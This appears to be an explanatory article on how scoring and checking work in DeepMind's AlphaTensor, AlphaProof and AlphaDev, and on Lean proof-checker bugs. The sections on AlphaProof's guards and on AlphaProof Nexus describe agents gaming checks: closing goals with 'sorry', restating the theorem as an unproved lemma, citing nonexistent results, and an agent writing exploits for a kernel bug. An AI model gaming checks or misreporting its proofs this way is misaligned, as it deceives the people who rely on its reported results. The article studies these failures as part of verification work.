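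The second loophole comes from the limit on moves, which stops a weak player from continuing forever. Without a further penalty, a game cut off at the limit would score the same as one that reached zero on the last allowed move. The program therefore lowers an unfinished game's score by an upper bound on the number of moves still needed. To compute this bound, it cuts the remaining tensor into matrix slices and adds up their ranks. The rank of a matrix is the number of rank-one terms needed to build it and, unlike the rank of a three-dimensional tensor, is easy to compute. The sum is an upper bound because a player could finish in that many moves by clearing the slices one by one.

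Suppose the limit were two moves and the player made moves 5 and 3 from Strassen's method. The slice for c₁₂ is empty and the other three each have rank 2, so the penalty is 6 and the total score is −8. If the limit had allowed Strassen's other five moves, the score would have been −7. The penalty for a nonzero remainder is always at least one point, so with the same move limit, every unfinished game scores below every finished one. The penalty also shrinks as the remainder gets simpler, so the agent can learn from it before its first win.

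### The 4×4 record depends on the arithmetic

Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method with 47, the first improvement in 50 years, but it works only modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The program reduced the board modulo 2 after every move, so a cell that would have held 2 in ordinary arithmetic counted as cleared. AlphaTensor also searched in ordinary arithmetic, where it found more than 14,000 essentially different methods with 49 multiplications and none with fewer.

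A method with whole-number coefficients works in any arithmetic, including modulo 2, but one that works modulo 2 may not work in others. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) describes Hensel lifting, the usual way to attempt a conversion. Hensel lifting solves a set of linear equations at each step to adjust the coefficients, so that the method's equations hold modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. It then looks for fractions that fit the result. The linear equations may have no solution, and nobody is known to have converted the 47-multiplication method.

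The record for multiplying 4x4 matrices of ordinary numbers is 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, found a method with 48 in 2025, but its coefficients are complex numbers, which make the arithmetic slower. Kaporin had announced a different 48-multiplication method, also with complex coefficients, in 2024. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, then removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method. They did this with a change of coordinates that keeps the method correct, leaves the number of multiplications the same, and makes every coefficient an ordinary fraction. Their version works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2, which excludes arithmetic modulo 2.

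*Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives a general procedure for such conversions. It also proves that no change of coordinates can give Kaporin's method real coefficients or AlphaEvolve's method whole-number coefficients. AlphaTensor's restriction to whole numbers therefore ruled out AlphaEvolve's method and all its equivalents, however large a set Fawzi and colleagues had chosen.

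No one yet knows whether 47 multiplications are enough outside arithmetic modulo 2. University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in a research catalogue, lists 48 as the best known, and Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) proved that any shorter method must change at least 13 of the 48 terms in one known method, so small repairs to that method may not be enough to reach 47.

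Modulo 2, AlphaTensor's record of 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices still stands, but other searches have beaten its result for 5×5 matrices. They use a flip graph, in which every position is a correct method and every step replaces one or two terms with others that have the same sum. Such a search can't produce a wrong method, so it doesn't need a penalty for unfinished games or a neural network. Medley and colleagues ran more than a billion steps per second on one graphics processor and found a method for 7×7 matrices with 245 multiplications, three fewer than the previous record.

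The number of multiplications in a small method was also meant to indicate how fast the total number of operations grows for very large matrices, which is expressed as an exponent. A method with 48 multiplications gives an exponent of 2.79, and one with 47 gives 2.78, but OpenAI's AI brought the exponent down to 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains that result. OpenAI claimed in a November preprint that 9/4 is the exact value, but a computer has checked only part of the proof, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Small methods may still be useful for matrices of practical size. Moran and colleagues point out that many earlier improvements to the exponent help only with astronomically large matrices. But the operations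 that TensorGame doesn't count make more of a difference at practical sizes.

### Additions and rounding errors

TensorGame's score does not count additions. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) counted the additions, subtractions and scalings by constants in the fast methods.

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Works in | Multiplications | Other operations | Exponent |
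|---|---|---|---|---|
| School method | Any arithmetic | 64 | 48 | 3 |
| Strassen's, in Winograd's variant, applied twice | Any arithmetic | 49 | 156 | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve's, with fractions | Arithmetic with division by 2 | 48 | 204 | 2.792 |
| AlphaTensor's | Modulo 2 | 47 | 170 | 2.777 |

The first program for the 48-multiplication method with fractions needed 315 other operations. A later version needed only 204, but both would have scored −48 in TensorGame.

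The 204-operation version uses one fewer multiplication than the 49-multiplication method but 48 more of the other operations. If a program applies it once to large blocks and multiplies the blocks in the ordinary way, it uses fewer operations in total when the blocks are larger than about 25×25. If the program instead repeats the method down to single numbers, the extra operations add up at every level. The leading term of the operation count is then about 7.4 *N*^2.792 with 48 multiplications and 5.7 *N*^2.807 with 49, so the 48-multiplication method uses fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows.

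Operation counts also don't determine how fast a method runs on real hardware, or how much hardware and power it needs. *AlphaEvolve-Based Rank-48 Algorithm for 4×4 Real-Valued Matrix Multiplication* (Napoli, 2026) presents a circuit for the 48-multiplication method. The circuit needed less hardware than one for the school method only when the input numbers had more than about 40 bits, and the school method's circuit was faster and used less power. When Fawzi and colleagues added measured running time to AlphaTensor's reward, the agent found methods that ran faster than Strassen's despite having more additions.

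The algebraic check also assumes exact arithmetic, but processors round their results. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, compare methods by a growth factor, which is how much an upper bound on the error grows with each level of recursion. When the inputs and the error are both measured by their largest entry, the factor is 288 for the first 48-multiplication method with fractions and 148 for a variant they designed for accuracy. TensorGame would score the two methods the same, although their error bounds differ by a factor of about 28 for 1,024×1,024 matrices, which take five levels of recursion.

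Strassen's method applied twice has a factor of 144 on that measure, slightly better than the new variant. If the inputs are measured by the square root of the sum of their squared entries, the new variant does better, with a factor of 25 compared with 47 for Strassen's method. The new variant was also more accurate than earlier fast methods in tests on random matrices, but it needs more operations than the 48-multiplication version with the fewest operations. A reward that included accuracy would have to specify how to measure error and how many extra operations to accept for a given improvement.

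### Counting costly gates in quantum circuits

*Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) adapts TensorGame to quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations, or gates, on quantum bits (qubits). On a quantum computer with error correction, Clifford gates use relatively few resources, but a general-purpose machine also needs another kind of gate, usually the T gate. A T gate uses about 100 times the resources, measured as qubits multiplied by time, of a CNOT, a common Clifford gate, between neighboring qubits. The agent, AlphaTensor-Quantum, therefore tries to minimize the number of T gates, known as the T-count.

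For a circuit with *N* qubits, the board is an *N*×*N*×*N* tensor of zeros and ones. A move is a list *u* of *N* zeros and ones and corresponds to one T gate. The program subtracts *uᵢuⱼuₖ* from each cell (*i*, *j*, *k*), modulo 2, and the move earns −1. When every cell is zero, the moves describe a circuit that is equivalent to the original, up to Clifford gates. Working modulo 2 is enough here because two T gates in a row on the same qubit make a Clifford gate, which the score doesn't penalize.

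Ruiz and colleagues also included known engineering shortcuts, called gadgets, in the reward. A Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1, needs at least seven T gates if built directly. With extra qubits and an efficient way of preparing special quantum states, it requires only the resources of two T gates. After each move, the program checks whether the last seven moves form a Toffoli gate. If they do, the seventh move receives a reward of +4 instead of −1, so the seven total −2. A similar rule gives 0 for the third move of a controlled-S gate, so its three moves also total −2. The agent receives no other information about gadgets and learns from the reward to play these patterns.

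With gadgets, the shortest game doesn't always score highest, since seven moves that form a Toffoli gate beat any three ordinary moves. The equivalence check is still exact, but the penalty for a gadget is an engineering estimate. An older way of building the Toffoli gate uses four T gates. If the penalty were based on that method, the seven moves would total −4, and three ordinary moves would score higher.

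The T-count is a proxy for all the resources needed to run a circuit. It excludes Clifford gates and the extra qubits that gadgets use or that the program adds when it prepares a circuit for the game. Ruiz and colleagues argue that the gadget qubits are not a serious limitation because a circuit can reuse them.

For circuits with at most 20 T gates, a theorem prover confirmed that the results without gadgets were the best that any decomposition of the tensor could achieve. Results for larger circuits have no such guarantee. The program splits circuits with more than 60 qubits and optimizes the parts separately. This probably explains why, without gadgets, it used 139 T gates for an 8-bit adder that an earlier method had built with 129.

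An exact check can certify a circuit the agent finds, but it can't ensure that another run will find one as good. *Reusability Report* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the results, in which two small circuits with gadgets had higher T-counts than Ruiz and colleagues reported. The new team lacked the exact training settings and some of the code. For one of the two circuits, it also had to train the agent on that circuit alone, whereas the original agent trained on a whole family of circuits.

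## Proof checkers and the statements they are given

AlphaTensor's results reduce to equations between whole numbers, but most mathematical claims need a proof. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving agent, writes proofs in Lean. Leo de Moura developed Lean at Microsoft in 2013, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's users have since built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

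### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, which specifies what counts as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks the proof with a small program called the kernel, which only has to confirm that the function accepts and returns what the type requires.

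People rarely write these objects by hand. They use tactics, which are small programs that build the object step by step while Lean displays the known facts and the remaining goals. In the example, one tactic assumes "P and Q" and leaves the goal "Q and P", and a second tactic derives the goal from the assumption. Tactics can have bugs, but the kernel checks the finished object and should reject it if a bug has made the proof invalid.

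Someone writing a proof in Lean can put "sorry" in place of a missing piece. Lean then treats that piece as proved and checks the rest. A proof is complete only when no "sorry" remains.

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. Most of the known failures come from a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended meaning.

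### A game with tactics as moves

Hubert and colleagues turned proving into a single-player game. The state is the text that Lean displays, and a move is a tactic, also written as text. There are too many possible tactics to list, so a 3-billion-parameter network generates a few at a time, and the search samples more at the positions it visits often. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, which favors short proofs.

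Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof scores such a position by its lowest-scoring subgoal, the one with the longest proof, rather than by the more natural sum over all the subgoals. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that take 7 tactics each, and another leaves two that take 1 and 11. Counting the split itself, the first proof has 15 tactics and the second has 13, so a sum would favor the second. AlphaProof favors the first, scoring it −8 and the second −12. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the agent to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

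The search follows AlphaZero's, with some changes. If the program estimates that a goal needs *T* more tactics, it uses the value

Q = γ^(*T* − 1)

where γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal that is one tactic from completion has a value of 1, and one that is ten tactics away has a value of 0.39. When choosing between tactics, the search favors high values. When choosing which subgoal to work on, it uses 1 − Q and so favors the one that looks hardest, because an easy subgoal is no use if the hard one has no proof.

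AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies, but AlphaProof has no opponent and can return to any earlier state. It therefore keeps one search tree until it finds a proof or disproof or runs out of computation. Unlike AlphaTensor, it gets no partial credit for an unfinished attempt, and its network trains only on successful proofs and disproofs.

The number of tactics is a crude measure of a proof's length. One call to a powerful tactic, such as Mathlib's solver for linear inequalities, counts the same as a trivial step but may do far more work. This hardly matters if people only want to know whether a theorem is true. A time limit on each tactic stops the agent from hiding a very long calculation in a single move.

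### AlphaProof's guards against false proofs

An agent rewarded for finishing proofs would benefit from using "sorry", which closes a goal without proving it. AlphaProof's environment therefore rejects a tactic if the proof object it produces contains "sorry". It also rejects a tactic that fails to run or produces a proof object of the wrong type.

Checking the type is awkward mid-proof because the other goals are still open, so the environment temporarily fills them with its own placeholder, an axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof) named "internalSorry". The environment uses the same placeholder when a goal splits, so that the search can treat each subgoal as a separate problem.

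To try to disprove a statement, the environment replaces the goal with its negation and justifies the swap with an axiom that a statement follows from its own refutation. Anyone who could use that axiom freely could "prove" any statement that Lean can refute.

Hubert and colleagues declared "internalSorry" private, which limits where other code can refer to it, but they describe this only as a way to discourage its use elsewhere. A final check outside the search environment is a stronger guard. The standard Lean program processes a file containing the full theorem and the agent's proof, and a separate command lists the axioms the proof depends on. The check would reject a proof that still relied on a placeholder, because it allows only three axioms, all built into Lean: that equivalent propositions are equal, a form of the axiom of choice, and a rule for grouping equivalent objects together.

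Hubert and colleagues report no case in which a false proof from AlphaProof passed these checks. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers also judged its proofs for the olympiad problems it solved.

### Why wrong statements are harmless in training

A theorem prover needs many different theorems to practice on, whereas every game of chess starts from the same position. People had written relatively few theorems in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language, which is called autoformalization. The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, because it translated each problem in several ways and did so again each time the process improved. Autoformalization took about 100,000 chip-days of computation, more than the 80,000 used to train AlphaProof on the results.

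Many of the statements were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team tested the process on 50 olympiad problems, and a panel of about three Lean experts judged 60% of the translations correct on the first attempt. The rate was 81% in algebra and 77% in number theory but only 33% in combinatorics, where problems often describe a situation in words. If the overall rate held for the training set, about 32 million statements would misstate the original problem. Olympiad problems may be harder to translate than most, so the real number could be much lower.

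A theorem mistranslated into a formal language is still a precise mathematical statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The formal statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

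AlphaProof would learn something valid from this statement. The training system randomly assigns the agent to prove or disprove each statement, and here a correct disproof consists of the three zeros and n = 3. The system does not retry a statement after a disproof, and it gives low priority to statements that the agent proves every time or never resolves. A bad translation can waste computation, but it can't teach the agent an invalid step, because Lean checks every argument against the statement as written.

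The prover also helped improve the translations. For some problems, the team had a reliable Lean version to compare against, so it used a low-compute version of AlphaProof to try to prove that a new translation was equivalent. The team added successful translations to the training data, which grew from about 7,000 examples to about 70,000. This check is exact, but it works only for problems that already have a correct Lean statement.

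### When the theorem itself matters

For the 2024 olympiad, experts wrote the five non-geometry problems in Lean by hand. One combinatorics problem was so hard to formalize that they could not finish it within the first day. AlphaProof solved three of the five and received full marks for each. In a side experiment, autoformalization translated those three correctly, so AlphaProof might have solved them without the experts. Someone would still have had to confirm that the translations were right.

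Problems that ask for an answer have an additional loophole. If a problem asks for all functions that satisfy a condition, "all functions that satisfy the condition" is correct by definition, and Lean could accept it even though a human judge would not. Hubert and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro propose 500 answers, and AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to the hardest. AlphaProof then concentrated its full proof attempts on the promising answers that remained.

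How much damage a wrong statement does depends on whether the error makes it false or makes it easier to prove. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so nobody can prove it, and the failure at least gives people a reason to suspect an error. If a statement is true but easier than the original, a proof can succeed without anyone noticing the error. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so any conclusion can be proved from them. Hubert and colleagues found both disprovable statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a public set of competition problems in Lean, and they tested AlphaProof on a corrected version. They also found errors in PutnamBench, another public set, and its maintainers then corrected them.

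A statement can also be too long for anyone to check easily. At the time of the Xena post, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof works, since a garbled definition would probably make the theorem false. But the proof could still work if an error made the theorem weaker, for example by including too many groups in the list.

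Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one the paper claims to prove. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that had code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

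### Open problems solved in an easier version

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaProof's approach to unsolved problems. In their system, AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini models write and revise a Lean proof that may contain gaps, and the strongest version can use AlphaProof to fill them. The team ran this version on 353 formal statements of problems from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed many open questions. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each.

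AlphaProof's tree search solved none of those nine. A much simpler method solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest problems. In this method, a language model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The proof checker seems to have mattered more here than the search method taken from games.

Markers in the Lean file show which parts the agent may edit, and a validator checks that the agent has made no unauthorized changes to the problem. These safeguards don't show whether the statement was correct to begin with. After each solution, experts compared the statement with the original question.

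Two of the nine solutions initially answered the wrong question. Problem 125 concerns two sets of whole numbers, those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set have positive density, meaning roughly that they make up a lasting share of all whole numbers. The Lean version used natural density, the value this share settles on as the numbers grow. But the share may never settle, in which case the set has no natural density and the answer is no for a trivial reason. The intended measure was lower density, the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, which always exists. Problem 741(i) had a similar ambiguity and needed upper density. The agent solved both problems again after the corrections, and the final count of nine includes only the corrected versions.

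The agent did less well on a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, who asked whether two families of functions are the same. The agent solved the problem for functions with real values, but Green then explained that he had meant complex values. The agent could not settle that version directly. A separate numerical search found a likely counterexample, the team wrote it in Lean, and the agent proved that it was a counterexample.

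For a second experiment, the team took 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini translated them into Lean, which made errors more likely than if people had written the formal statements. The agent therefore first had to prove "test lemmas" confirming that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. This catches a wrong definition of the sequence but can miss a mistake in the conjecture about it, so the team also reviewed the results by hand. They counted 44 proofs of correctly stated, previously unproved conjectures.

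Errors probably remain among the other statements. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that reuses the conjectures, says that some are probably misformalized but still useful for comparing language models. Every model is tested on the same statements, so an error does less harm to a ranking than to a claim about a particular conjecture. *h1* (2026) lists eight problems that another prover solved, two of them only after someone corrected a faulty statement.

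Two in nine and two in eight are not estimates of how often formal statements are wrong in general, because an error that makes a problem easier also makes an agent more likely to solve it. Solved problems should therefore contain more such errors than a random sample. A search over hundreds of open problems favors statements with these errors, just as a search over designs favors designs that benefit from scoring errors.

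AlphaProof Nexus also shows how a score can mislead when no proof kernel checks it. Lean only accepts or rejects complete proofs, so it could not rank the partial proofs in an evolving population. The team had a cheaper Gemini model compare them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-ranked attempts on problems the agent had failed to solve, they often found the whole difficulty inside one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the agent not to do this had no effect. Other attempts relied on "established" results that did not exist. None of these highly ranked attempts counted as a finished proof, because each still contained a "sorry".

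### Bugs in the checker

A kernel bug is more serious than a bad statement because it can let through a proof of anything. Bug hunters therefore try to prove False, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which every other statement follows.

Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious program could interfere with the kernel if both run in the same process. The remedy is to export the finished proof as a plain list of definitions and proof objects, in which nothing runs, and give that list to a separate checker. One tool, comparator, checks the exported proof and confirms that its theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement. Another, nanoda, is an independent version of the kernel written in Rust.

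Lean's developers fixed a series of kernel bugs in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. His file contained no "sorry", but another bug, this one in Lean's kernel, caused the kernel to accept it. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another user reduced the file to a short proof of False three days later, and the developers released a fix within an hour of that report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2*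 (2026) explains that nanoda did not have this bug. But nanoda had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both.

More fixes followed in August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records how nanoda fared against several of the flaws.

| Flaw in the official kernel | Version with the fix | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checks on nested data types | 4.32.2 | Lacked this flaw but had another |
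| Equality test that depended on earlier tests | 4.33.1 | Rejected both known exploits |
| Faulty test of whether a type is a proposition | 4.33.1 | Accepted the false proof |
| Memory counter that could overflow | 4.33.1 | Not affected |

Using several independent checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. In the third case, two separately written kernels accepted the same false proof, although Lean's developers believe that another checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it.

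A false proof can appear to have been checked even when the kernel is not involved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a flaw in a function that cuts up strings of text made Lean 4.33.1 display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct.

People found these bugs by looking for them, often with AI. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. This is somewhat reassuring about current agents, but it is weaker evidence about long training runs, which would reinforce any false proof that the agent happened to produce and the checker accepted. An OpenAI agent has already written two working exploits for the faulty equality test.

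Breitner, who works on Lean, considers verified checkers the real solution. These programs come with a mathematical proof that they never accept a false theorem. One long-running project is lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the effort to verify it had already exposed one bug in the official kernel. Breitner's own verified checker, con-leche, was new when a proof gave it an unusually large test.

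### Certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria from the Xena post: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

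The statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had examined. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Details like these exclusions cause trouble in other formal statements. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula uses *n* + 1 to give the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input, so the statement excludes that point.

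For the second criterion, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the export took up about 62 gigabytes. Compilation alone would have been weak evidence, because the code used Lean 4.33.1, the same version that had displayed the nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem.

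To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, the community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both found that this statement matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. Sutherland also compared the Mathlib files used in the proof with the official ones, byte for byte, because an altered file could have changed the meaning of a term in the theorem without changing the theorem's wording. Another check found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, the same three that AlphaProof's final check allows.

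Several checkers then examined the proof itself. Nanoda accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean accepted every module, although five needed a higher step limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron, another verified checker, that came with the latest Lean release initially gave no verdict because they did not support one data type in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it. By the time of the certification, con-ron, Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers in other programming languages had also checked the proof.

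Con-leche and con-ron also address whether Lean's logic itself contains a contradiction that a proof could exploit, a question that more copies of the kernel could not settle. Their correctness proofs show that they cannot accept a false theorem as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Those proofs cover the design of the checkers. The agreement between programs in different languages makes it unlikely that a fault in one compiler or computer produced the result.

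## Correctness tests and measured running time in AlphaDev

A proof in Lean covers every case of a theorem. AlphaDev, DeepMind's agent for finding faster low-level routines, is instead rewarded according to a program's outputs on test inputs and its measured or estimated speed. A small set of tests can prove that a program for sorting a few numbers is correct, but no set of timings can show which correct program is fastest on every machine.

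Software that sorts a long list usually breaks it into short pieces and runs a small routine on each piece, so these routines run very often. Mankowitz and colleagues looked for two kinds of routine. A fixed sort handles lists of one specific length, so sort 3 takes exactly three numbers. A variable sort handles lists up to a maximum length, which is five numbers for VarSort5.

### AssemblyGame

AlphaDev writes programs by playing a single-player game called AssemblyGame. The program starts empty, and each move appends one instruction for an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. For sorting, the main instructions copy a value, compare two values, copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result, or jump to another part of the program. Most copying is between registers, which are storage slots inside the processor.

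After each move, the game runs the unfinished program on all the test inputs. The neural network receives the instructions so far and the resulting contents of the registers and memory. One part of the reward compares the program's outputs with the expected ones. The other part either penalizes each instruction or depends on the program's running time (latency). The game ends after a limited number of moves.

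The designers banned some moves to make the search smaller. A program has to read memory locations in order and start using registers in order, which removes many programs that differ only in their labels. It also can't make two comparisons in a row, because the second would overwrite the result of the first.

A reward that gave too much weight to speed would favor programs that don't sort, because an empty program is the fastest possible. Mankowitz and colleagues count a fast but incorrect program as a loss, so a badly chosen weight could waste search time but couldn't make an incorrect program count as a success. Programs built from the sorting instructions also can't interfere with the timer, a safeguard that is lost when a system writes whole programs.

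### Why the tests need ties

Testing can prove a fixed sort correct for all inputs, just as TensorGame's equations prove a multiplication method correct for all matrices. The routine compares its inputs only with one another, never with a constant. It therefore handles 3, 1, 2 the same way as 90, −5, 40, which has the same relative order, and one test for each possible relative order is enough.

Those orders have to include ties. Consider a routine for two numbers, *a* and *b*, that writes its results to two registers, "low" and "high", which both start at 0:

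| Step | *a* = 3, *b* = 7 | *a* = 7, *b* = 3 | *a* = 5, *b* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare *a* with *b* | Less | Greater | Equal |
| If less, copy *a* to low and *b* to high | 3, 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| If greater, copy *b* to low and *a* to high | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 0, 0 |

The routine passes both tests in which the numbers differ, but it turns 5, 5 into 0, 0. Changing "if less" to "if less or equal" fixes this.

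AlphaDev's rules forbid reading an empty register, which would exclude this routine. But with three numbers, the same mistake is possible without an empty register. Suppose a program sorts its inputs correctly, then copies the largest number to a spare register. It overwrites that copy with the smallest number only if the smallest is strictly less than the middle one. It then outputs the spare register's value, followed by the middle and largest numbers. This gives the right result for all six orders of three different numbers, but turns 1, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 2.

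Three numbers have 13 possible orders: six without ties, six in which exactly two numbers are equal, and one in which all three are equal. Mankowitz and colleagues tested candidates on all 13 during training. The number of tests grows quickly with the length of the list.

| Numbers to sort | Orders without ties | Orders with ties | Lists of zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 16 |
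| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, searched for fixed sorts without a neural network and tested them only on orderings of distinct numbers. They argue that these tests are enough because the programs contain no constants. The three-number program above is a counterexample, since it uses only instructions they allow. It doesn't prove that any of their published routines is wrong, but their tests would not have caught a routine that fails on ties.

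Another experiment used too few tests. A general-purpose constraint solver, one of the methods compared, could not find a program for sorting four numbers that passed all 24 tests. Given only some of the tests, it found a program that passed those within 23 minutes, but every program it produced before the time limit was incorrect. Removing tests had made the search easier because programs that don't sort correctly could pass the remaining ones.

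### Testing with zeros and ones

Testing every order of six or more numbers slowed AlphaDev's training considerably. Mankowitz and colleagues wanted to use a classical theorem about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are out of order. According to the theorem, a sorting network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers. Six numbers would then take 64 tests instead of 4,683.

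The theorem does not hold for AlphaDev's programs, in which comparing and copying are separate instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues give a program of 26 instructions that correctly sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones, but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4, losing the 1 and repeating the 2. An agent trained on only those 16 tests could have received a perfect correctness score for this program.

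To solve this, Mankowitz and colleagues restricted the moves. The game allows a conditional copy only if, on every list of zeros and ones where the last comparison found two equal values, the value to be copied and the value it might replace both equal them too. They proved that the theorem holds for programs that obey this rule, so passing the short set of tests again proves a program correct. The rule may exclude some good programs. With it and several other changes, a variant of AlphaDev saved three instructions on sort 6, two on sort 7 and one on sort 8 compared with the best human versions.

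The code that Mankowitz and colleagues released for sorts 3 to 8 and the variable sorts comes with exhaustive tests.

### Eighty inputs for VarInt

AlphaDev also worked on a decoder for VarInt, a format that stores small numbers in fewer bytes. Each byte holds seven bits of the number and one bit that indicates whether another byte follows. The number 300 is 2 × 128 + 44, so it takes two bytes, one for the 44 and one for the 2. The baseline routine for AlphaDev's decoder handles up to five bytes, which hold 35 bits of data.

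The 80 test inputs don't prove the decoder correct, because it does arithmetic on its inputs and uses constants, so its behavior depends on the actual input values. The risk of an undetected error may be small, since there are only five lengths and a short program has little room for special cases. But getting the same assurance as for the sorts would require a proof or far more tests.

AlphaDev's decoder was about three times as fast as the human version on single values. Part of the speedup came from using one addition instruction to clear the extra bit in a byte and record whether it was set, which normally takes two instructions.

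### How AlphaDev times a program

Mankowitz and colleagues timed each program 1,000 times with a counter in the processor. Each time, the program sorted 10,000 random inputs, or 30,000 random integers for sort 3. They define the program's latency as the fifth percentile of these measurements, roughly the 50th fastest.

The fifth percentile filters out the effect of most interruptions. Suppose an undisturbed measurement takes 100 microseconds, and interruptions lengthen half of the measurements by an average of 40 microseconds. The mean is then 120 microseconds, and it would vary with how busy the machines were. The fifth percentile stays near 100 as long as at least one measurement in 20 is undisturbed. The minimum would also stay near 100, but it depends on a single reading, which might be faulty.

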